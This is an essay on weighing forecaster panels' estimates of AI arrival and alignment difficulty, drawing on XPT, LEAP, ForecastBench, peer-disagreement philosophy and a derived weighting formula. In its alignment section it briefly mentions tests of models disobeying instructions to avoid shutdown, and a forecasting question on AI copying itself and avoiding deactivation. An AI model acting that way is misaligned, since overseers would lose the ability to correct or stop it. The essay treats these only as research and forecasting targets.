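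Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts, has passed one real test. In a randomized experiment, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as forecasters scored on the actual outcomes, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. The method therefore seems to make people work about as hard as an ordinary forecasting contest does. But it can't detect a mistake that the forecasters share, because it compares forecasts with other forecasts. A high score on a question about 2100 shows that a forecaster can predict her colleagues' answers, which is evidence about AI only if those colleagues understand AI.

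### LEAP's forecasts so far

LEAP's questions are newer and its panelists have seen ChatGPT and its successors, so they might have corrected the XPT's error, but the results so far are mixed.

In Wave 8, the panel forecast the length of the longest software task that any AI model will complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes human experts. METR calls this length the model's 80% time horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public.

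The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In 18 days, the measured horizon had risen by 80% of the increase that the superforecasters expected by the end of the year. Even if it had then doubled only every two years, it would have passed 3.5 hours by September.

One result above the median is little evidence against the superforecasters, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see this half the time. It matters more that the error is in the same direction as in the XPT. Their median year for an eight-hour horizon, 2028, may also be too late, since reaching eight hours from 3 hours and 6 minutes takes fewer than one and a half doublings. But the experts' median was 2030, so the superforecasters, who expected slower progress than the experts in the XPT,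 expected faster progress on this question. Using the XPT to adjust only the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster progress would therefore widen the gap between the two groups.

The experts made a clearer error in an earlier wave, Wave 4, from November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) covers it in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time FRI published the results. The superforecasters probably didn't do much better, because FRI says the two groups gave similar forecasts on most questions in that wave, and that experts tended to expect more progress when the groups differed.

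A reader of FRI's post objected that the set had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models combined. The small set is a good reason not to read the jump from about 7% to 33% as a fivefold increase in ability. But the forecast was still too slow, because the question was about the best score by one system, and that score reached the level expected for 2030 about five years early.

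The medians also don't show that some forecasters may have been right. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. FRI plans to identify the panelists who do best on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. A record on these questions would be more useful for judging AI timelines than a record on elections, provided there are enough questions to separate skill from a general tendency to give high answers.

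### The quarrel over ForecastBench

LEAP participants also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. ForecastBench, which FRI runs, compares AI systems' forecasts with those that a group of superforecasters made in 2024. In Wave 5, published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' standard on this benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

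Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes that word, pointing out that many panelists who gave early dates also explained why an early win wouldn't mean much. The human forecasts all come from one exercise in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Many questions are about weather, sport or financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. FRI also tests many systems every two weeks, so one of them could eventually pass the mark by luck. But one superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

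The 2028 forecast is about one benchmark, including its flaws, so it doesn't show that superforecasters are optimistic about AI in general. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in making this argument, but anyone can check it against the panelists' explanations.

Events then moved faster than any of the three median forecasts had predicted. In the spring, superforecasters still led comfortably on questions taken from prediction markets. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) gives their Brier score as about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. It also reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March, but only one of them still did in April.

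In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

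FRI itself gives substantial caveats. It last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and the results fit parity between AI and superforecasters better than a win for AI. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would fix the largest weakness, the lack of answers from them since 2024.

Good Judgment also objects that the systems may answer market questions largely by copying market prices, since an earlier FRI post found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price they had received. None beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median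 came closest. Both may therefore be near a limit that the market sets, in which case equal scores would be weak evidence of which would do better without seeing a price.

Other results also conflict. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup against hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that Metaculus's professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots on its leaderboard, and had beaten the bots in four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Those comparisons are old by the standards of AI, and one contest is a small sample, so neither settles whether AIs now forecast better than the best humans.

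The superforecasters' median forecast of 2028 now looks more likely to be too late than too early, but it was the closest of the three medians. That makes it a better forecast than the experts' if the benchmark is trustworthy. If the benchmark is flawed, as Good Judgment argues, the superforecasters still predicted its behavior well, but their success is weak evidence about AGI.

Even if AI systems truly matched superforecasters overall, they couldn't replace superforecasters on the alignment question, because it is conditional on someone building APS systems. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, FRI had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions. The experts its author spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

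### From three years to thirty

The XPT's resolved AI questions covered less than three years. Even if the people who did best on them, or on the whole set of 38, also have the most reliable views about 2100, their accuracy gives little help in choosing between views of long-range risk. FRI found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and views of long-range risk, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants was not reliably more or less worried than the others.

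So neither side in the argument over AI risk can claim to have the better forecasters. Short-range skill may still be useful at long range. A test like this could miss a tendency for accurate forecasters to favour one view, because all the participants were fairly skilled, 38 questions are too few to measure small differences in skill well, and most of the questions weren't about AI.

Karger and colleagues found a pattern that counts somewhat against the more worried side. The strongest believers in AI risk made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of being proved wrong. But somebody who sincerely expects a sudden change in the 2040s would also give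 ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, and misjudging other participants' views does not show that someone is wrong about AI.

Evidence about accuracy beyond five years is scarce. *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* extrapolates from the Good Judgment Project and finds the data at least compatible with superforecasters' accuracy declining "fairly slowly" at longer ranges. The claim is weak because the tournament asked only short-range questions. A former prediction-market trader replied that the answer depends entirely on the subject, because anyone can predict that the Sun will exist in ten years and nobody can predict a coin toss. Old predictions don't help much either. Open Philanthropy points out that many were too vague to score, and that the information needed to check others is secret, unreliable or no longer collected.

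The best exception is a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, before superforecasters existed. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored these forecasts, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors call the specialists' success the surprise finding. It contradicts the common view that experts on world politics can hardly beat well-informed generalists.

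For AI, this result is a reason to consult specialists as well as superforecasters, who are mostly generalists. AGI resembles nuclear weapons in some ways, because a small number of well-funded programmes determine when it arrives and specialists can follow them closely. But several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, so the specialists had past cases to learn from, whereas nobody has built AGI. The generalists in that study also hadn't been selected for their accuracy, as superforecasters are. The result therefore doesn't show how much to trust each group on AI.

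The next XPT questions resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI specialists gave it 9%. A "yes" would favour the specialists by nine to one, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to one (99 to 91), so it would be very weak evidence about which group was right.

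### Whether the error extends to alignment

No forecasting question about how hard it is to align advanced AI has resolved, so a reader can only ask whether forecasters who get capabilities wrong are also likely to get alignment wrong.

Expecting AI to arrive sooner would raise forecasts of catastrophe, but perhaps not by much. If Good Judgment's panel had been certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, rather than 80% sure, the product of its answers to Carlsmith's six premises would have been only a quarter higher. Earlier arrival could also raise the answers to the later premises, because it leaves more time before 2070. But those answers concern how people respond to dangerous AI, and benchmark scores don't test them.

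If superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress because they distrust forecasts of rapid change, the same distrust might make them underestimate the chance of an AI takeover. The XPT's results give this some support, since superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and climate technology. But this distrust made their climate forecasts more accurate. It would also improve their takeover forecasts if society adapts to AI about as gradually as it has adopted new ways of producing energy.

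It isn't clear whether the habit would lead forecasters to overestimate or underestimate the difficulty of alignment. A forecaster who expects little change might assume that people will control AI as they have controlled earlier software, or that methods of control will improve slowly and fall behind. Good Judgment's reviewers gave answers on timelines and alignment that were nearly uncorrelated, but this is weak evidence about whether they shared an error. The correlation could still have been close to zero if every reviewer's answers had been too low on both questions.

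The XPT's record is therefore a reason to expect AI sooner than its superforecasters did in 2022, but it gives no basis for raising or lowering Good Judgment's 58% for alignment difficulty. Organisers could start building a record on alignment by asking forecasters to predict the results of tests that laboratories will run within a year or two, such as how often a new model disobeys instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The closest existing question, from the adversarial collaboration, is about AI copying itself and avoiding deactivation, which mainly concerns whether AI could escape control rather than whether it would try.

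## How to set the weight of a divided panel

Suppose a reader puts the chance that alignment will be difficult at 20%, then learns that Good Judgment's reviewers, working alone, averaged about 50%. The weight she gives the panel is the share of the distance she moves from her estimate to theirs, measured in log-odds. It ranges from 0 if she keeps her own estimate to 1 if she adopts the panel's.

### The argument from division

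The reviewers' answers ran from 5% to 100%, which suggests a quick argument for a weight near 0:

1. Superforecasters disagree widely about how hard alignment will be.
2. At most some of them can be near the truth.
3. So skill at forecasting doesn't settle the question.
4. So their aggregate deserves little weight.

Step 1 is true, though some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the question. Step 2 is hard to deny. Two people with the same evidence might reasonably hold slightly different probabilities, but not probabilities as far apart as 5% and 100%. Step 3 follows if "settle" means "guarantee a good answer", since people with similar records gave very different answers.

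Step 4 doesn't follow. However much forecasters disagree, averaging removes much of their individual error but leaves their shared error in place. Step 4 needs the further premise that the forecasters share a large error, and their disagreement is at best weak evidence of that.

Step 4 also leaves out that a reader who gives the panel little weight is giving her own estimate a lot. If the disagreement shows that careful people often get this question wrong, she may have got it wrong too. So the argument needs the further premise that her error is small compared with the panel's.

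### What philosophers say about divided peers

Philosophers have long debated how to respond when an equally competent person disagrees. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, which says you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. Elga counts someone as your peer if, before thinking the question through, you would expect them to be as likely as you to be right if the two of you disagreed.

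Elga's main argument uses an example from horse racing. Suppose Maya and Leo judge 100 close finishes from equally good seats and disagree every time. If Maya could reasonably be 70% sure she was right each time, she could conclude, without anyone checking the results, that she had been right about 70 times and was the better judge. Elga finds this absurd, so he thinks she should be only 50% sure each time.

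Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, is also sympathetic to splitting the difference. He and Elga both make an exception for absurd answers. If two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads and one gets $43 each while the other gets $450, more than the whole bill, the first can mostly ignore the second's answer. A reader might similarly treat a forecaster who assigned 100% probability to alignment being difficult. But Elga adds that if each person finds the other's answer absurd, and such disputes have gone either way in the past, the two answers should again get equal weight.

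On Elga's view, disagreement among a person's peers changes the figure she should move towards, but not the weight she should give it. He accepts that someone with 99 independent peers should give her own opinion a weight of one in a hundred. A reader who regarded 20 reviewers as independent peers would therefore give her own estimate a weight of 1/21 and the panel 20/21, or about 0.95, however much the reviewers disagreed with each other. Her estimate would move from 20% to 48%.

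Elga thinks people have fewer peers than this suggests. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these other questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as herself about abortion. Similarly, a reader who expects fast AI progress may not consider someone a peer if that person thinks recent progress is mostly hype.

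That could become an excuse to ignore everyone who disagrees, so it matters whether she has independent grounds for it. She has some on AI progress, because benchmark results have come in, but almost none on alignment. Elga says the equal weight view gives no definite answer when two people disagree about so much that no neutral basis is left for judging the other person.

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, rejects the equal weight view because it lets people's opinions replace the evidence those opinions are about. On his total evidence view, both the opinions and the evidence count. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to her colleagues one at a time. Each tells her it is unsound. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain she is right. But the proof is still very strong evidence, and one colleague's mistake shouldn't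 cancel it.

Kelly also argues that the opinions of evenly divided peers pull a person towards suspending judgement rather than cancelling out, because more of her total evidence now favours being unsure. The effect is modest with two peers, but as more give their opinions, it can outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

However, this holds only if they reached their opinions independently. Kelly borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction about meaning that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. Someone who adopts her teacher's belief adds little evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. The argument from division lacks a premise about whether people share errors in this way.

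On Kelly's view, where the reader at 20% should end up depends on whether the arguments about alignment really support 20%. If they do, she should end up between 20% and 50%, and closer to 50% the more independent the reviewers were. If she misjudged the arguments, she has no special reason to stay near 20%. This seems right in principle, but she has nothing like a proof to check, so Kelly's view gives her a reason to keep some of her own opinion but no way to work out how much.

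Jehle and Fitelson (2009) point out in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* that even “equal weight” is less exact than it sounds. In Kelly's example, an agnostic gives God's existence a 50% chance and an atheist gives it 10%. Kelly has them meet at 30%, the average of their probabilities. Averaging their log-odds would give 25%.

### How people responded to these forecasts

Carlsmith gave his argument a 5% chance of being right, and the superforecasters gave it 1%. He lowered his estimate only a little in response. He found few of the reviewers' written arguments persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust raw numbers on long-range questions, where superforecasters have little record. He was also less willing to defer on whether permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe, since he regards that as largely a question of ethics.

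Carlsmith's other reason was that he already knew many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. How far someone should move does depend on how surprising the news is. Suppose someone at 5% would go up to 7% if a panel turned out to be at least as worried as she is. If she thought there was an 80% chance that the panel would be less worried, learning that it is should lower her estimate to 4.5%, because 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 7% = 5%. If she had thought the two results equally likely, she should go down to 3%. Carlsmith accepts that he has to move at least a little for this reason.

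It's less clear how much the weak written arguments should count against the panel. Carlsmith himself suggests that forecasters' main advantage may be how they weigh each consideration, which is hard to put into words. A good forecaster could therefore write an unconvincing review and still give a good estimate.

In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's post about its adversarial collaboration, a forecaster with Good Judgment argued that failing to persuade superforecasters is an "extremely strong signal" that a complicated argument isn't good enough. He was claiming that the worried side's confidence is poorly justified, not that superforecasters are right about the risk. He also thought AI safety researchers have more reason to be biased, since if they are right, they are some of the most important people in history. He would have felt quite differently if the sceptics had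 raised their forecasts to 1% or 2%.

Others replied that FRI had chosen those sceptics for their low forecasts, and that several of the worried participants had equally good records on short-range geopolitical questions. The forecaster conceded the point about selection but noted that the XPT's superforecasters, whom nobody had chosen for scepticism, hadn't changed their forecasts much either. His argument is reasonable for readers whose worry rests on the same chain of reasoning. It gives them grounds to trust their own estimates less, and so to give the panel more weight, even if the panel is no more accurate than they had thought.

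Before the XPT results came out, Scott Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%. He felt torn between trusting his own judgement and following the rule he would want others to follow, which is to listen to experts. He settled on 20% to 25%, which gives the superforecasters' median of 0.38% a weight of only 0.08 to 0.14 in log odds. He was partly influenced by a participant's account of the discussions, which made the sceptics' arguments sound weak to him.

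Alexander also mentions a compromise in which a person acts on the adjusted estimate but keeps her own estimate separate. This is useful because if everyone publishes adjusted estimates, readers can't tell how many independent opinions there are.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compares AI company leaders, published AI researchers, forecasters on Metaculus, the XPT's superforecasters and Samotsvety, and finds none of them especially reliable. Company leaders know the most about coming systems but have reasons to exaggerate. The superforecasters know less about AI, and some of their predictions have already proved wrong. All three groups of forecasters earned their track records on near-term events. The article puts some weight on every group and concludes that expert opinion neither rules in nor rules out AGI before 2030.

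Putting some weight on every group makes sense if the groups have different faults, because their errors then partly cancel. The article also gives a good example of why a split is not a reason to do nothing. If 30% of experts say that a plane will explode and 70% say it won't, passengers should act as if there is a serious risk.

### A formula for the weight

D'Qrill's *Higher-order evidence, reliability, and peer disagreement* describes a minister who gets different probabilities from a dozen experts and knows how reliable each of them is. The reader's problem is harder because she has to estimate the experts' reliability before she can calculate how much weight to give the panel.

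Let T be the variance of her own error in log-odds. The error variance of the panel's average is B + S/n, where B is the variance of the shared error, S is the variance of the forecasters' personal errors and n is their number. If she gives the panel a weight of w, her new estimate is (1 − w) times her own log-odds plus w times the panel's. As long as her error is independent of the panel's, the error variance of the new estimate is:

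(1 − w)²T + w²(B + S/n)

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to w is zero:

−2(1 − w)T + 2w(B + S/n) = 0

w = T / (T + B + S/n)

So the panel's weight depends on how large her error is compared with the panel's. Suppose T is 2.25, which means her typical error is 1.5. If the right answer were 50%, she would typically say something like 18% or 82%. With S at 3.9 and n at 20, as for the reviewers' answers on alignment, the results are:

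| Shared error (B) | Personal errors (S) | Weight | Reader moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.92 | 47% |
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.65 | 38% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 39% |

Adding a moderate shared error lowers the panel's weight by nine points, and removing about three quarters of the disagreement restores only one. Disagreement alone would lower the weight to 0.2 only if S were 180. A shared error could lower it that far with a B of about 8.8, but the panel's average would then typically be wrong by enough to turn 50% into 5% or 95%.

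Someone who gives a panel little weight should therefore be ready to defend a large B or a small T. For example, Alexander's weight of 0.08 to 0.14 is right only if the superforecasters' typical error is about 2.5 to 3.4 times as large as his own. That is possible, but a poor opinion of their arguments wouldn't be enough to show it.

A T of 2.25 is also generous to the reader, because it assumes that she is much more accurate than a single superforecaster, whose error variance is 4.9 if B is 1. If she is only as accurate as one superforecaster, and her errors are independent of theirs, the panel's weight rises from 0.65 to 0.80.

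### Separate weights for arrival and alignment

The same superforecasters may have a larger shared error on one question than on another, so the reader should choose B separately for each.

For arrival, she can start from the XPT's resolved AI questions, where the superforecasters were about 1.2 further off than the experts in log-odds. Squaring 1.2 gives a B of about 1.4. She can also compare two panels. If their shared errors are independent and equally large, the squared gap between their averages should be about 2B, plus a little for personal errors. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance of AGI by 2050, and Samotsvety gave 63% three months later. That gap of 1.9 in log-odds gives a B of about 1.8. The two panels used different definitions of AGI, and neither method can detect an error common to both groups it compares, but 1.5 is still a defensible guess for B.

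Alignment forecasts have no track record. Comparing panels gives a B close to zero, since Good Judgment's final median was 58% and the median among Carlsmith's earlier reviewers was 57.5%. But both groups had read the same report, so they could share a mistake from it. On the related question of catastrophe given AGI, Good Judgment's 6% and Samotsvety's 38% imply a B of about 2.6, though some of that gap comes from different wording. The alignment forecasts are also more than three years old. A cautious reader might choose a B of 4, which means the panel could easily say 12% or 88% when the right answer is 50%. A reader more impressed by the matching medians could defend a B of 1.

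The table again takes a reader at 20% and a panel at 50%, and keeps S/n at about 0.2.

| Question | B | T | Weight | Reader moves from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 36% |
| Alignment | 4 | 2.25 | 0.35 | 29% |
| Alignment, if she is less reliable on it too | 4 | 4 | 0.49 | 33% |

She should give the panel less weight on alignment only if the question is harder for the panel than for her, perhaps because she works on it. If the question is hard for everyone, as in the last row, T rises along with B and the weight may hardly change. People often overlook this when they say that nobody can forecast alignment and then go back to their own view.

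She can also reduce the effect of B by finding a second panel. If each panel's shared error has a variance of 1.5 and the two errors are independent, averaging the panels lowers the error variance from 1.7 to about 0.85 and raises the weight for arrival from 0.57 to 0.73. Adding a thousand more people to the original panel would raise the weight only to 0.60.

### Where the formula needs help

The formula assumes that the reader's error is independent of the panel's. If she has read the same report as the reviewers, she may have made the same mistake. Suppose B is 1 and she shares all of that error, so 1 of her error variance of 2.25 is shared and 1.25 is her own. Moving towards the panel can't fix the shared part, so the weight depends only on the errors they don't share. It becomes 1.25 / (1.25 + 0.195), or about 0.87, up from 0.65. She therefore has reason to defer more to the panel, but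 also to be less confident in her final estimate, which has an error variance of about 1.2 instead of 0.8.

B also describes an error whose direction the reader doesn't know. If she knows the direction, she should correct the panel's figure before moving towards it. For example, suppose she gave AGI by 2050 a 40% chance in 2022, when the XPT's superforecasters gave it 20.5%. At a weight of 0.57, she would go down to 28%. If she first corrects their figure to 46%, to allow for the 1.2 in log-odds by which they fell short of the experts, she goes up to 43%, which no choice of B could make her do.

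If she set B at 1.5 because of those XPT results and then also corrects for them, she counts the same error twice, so she should lower B to cover only her doubt about the size of the correction. She also shouldn't apply the correction unchanged to LEAP's 2026 forecasts, because LEAP's superforecasters have already seen much of the progress that surprised the XPT superforecasters.

Splitting into camps lowers a panel's weight. The reviewers split into two camps on whether APS systems will be feasible by 2070, so about 2.8 should replace S/n for them. With B at 1.5, this lowers their weight from 0.58 to 0.34.

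Treating the camps as two scenarios is better still, because the reader can then use what she knows about the assumptions behind them. Weighting the camps' averages of 81% and 16% by size gives about 59%. If she concludes from the arguments that the optimistic camp is 90% likely to have the better assumption, she gets about 75%. She can also ask which plans would work in both scenarios, a question she would miss if she saw only the 59%.

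For small probabilities of very bad outcomes, the choice between the reviewers' median and mean can matter as much as the weight they get. Suppose a reader gives overall catastrophe a 5% chance and the reviewers a weight of 0.35. Her estimate falls to 1.8% if she moves towards their median of 0.25%, but only to 4.0% if she moves towards their mean of 2.6%. For decisions about prevention, the mean is usually the better target.

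Some decisions don't depend on the exact figure. The Good Judgment forecaster who thought the worried side's argument had failed also said that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would probably justify spending a small part of world output on AI safety. A reader who agrees can support that spending without first deciding how much weight to give each side.

### Common mistakes

- Using the spread as if it were the error of the average. Putting S in the formula instead of S/n cuts the weight in the main example from 0.65 to 0.31, which only a panel split into camps could justify.
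- Choosing the weight after seeing the answer. A reader who trusts superforecasters when they agree with her and finds faults in their record when they don't will never learn anything from them. She should write down T and B first.
- Treating surveys of the same people as separate evidence. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration had all taken part in the XPT, so someone who has already moved towards the XPT's superforecasters shouldn't move the full distance again.
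- Moving towards the answer to a different question. Good Judgment's 1% for catastrophe is no reason to lower an estimate of alignment difficulty, because the same panel gave alignment difficulty 58%.
- Passing on an adjusted estimate as an independent one. If ten people each move most of the way towards a panel and someone then averages their ten answers, the result is mostly the panel's view again, with ten more names attached.
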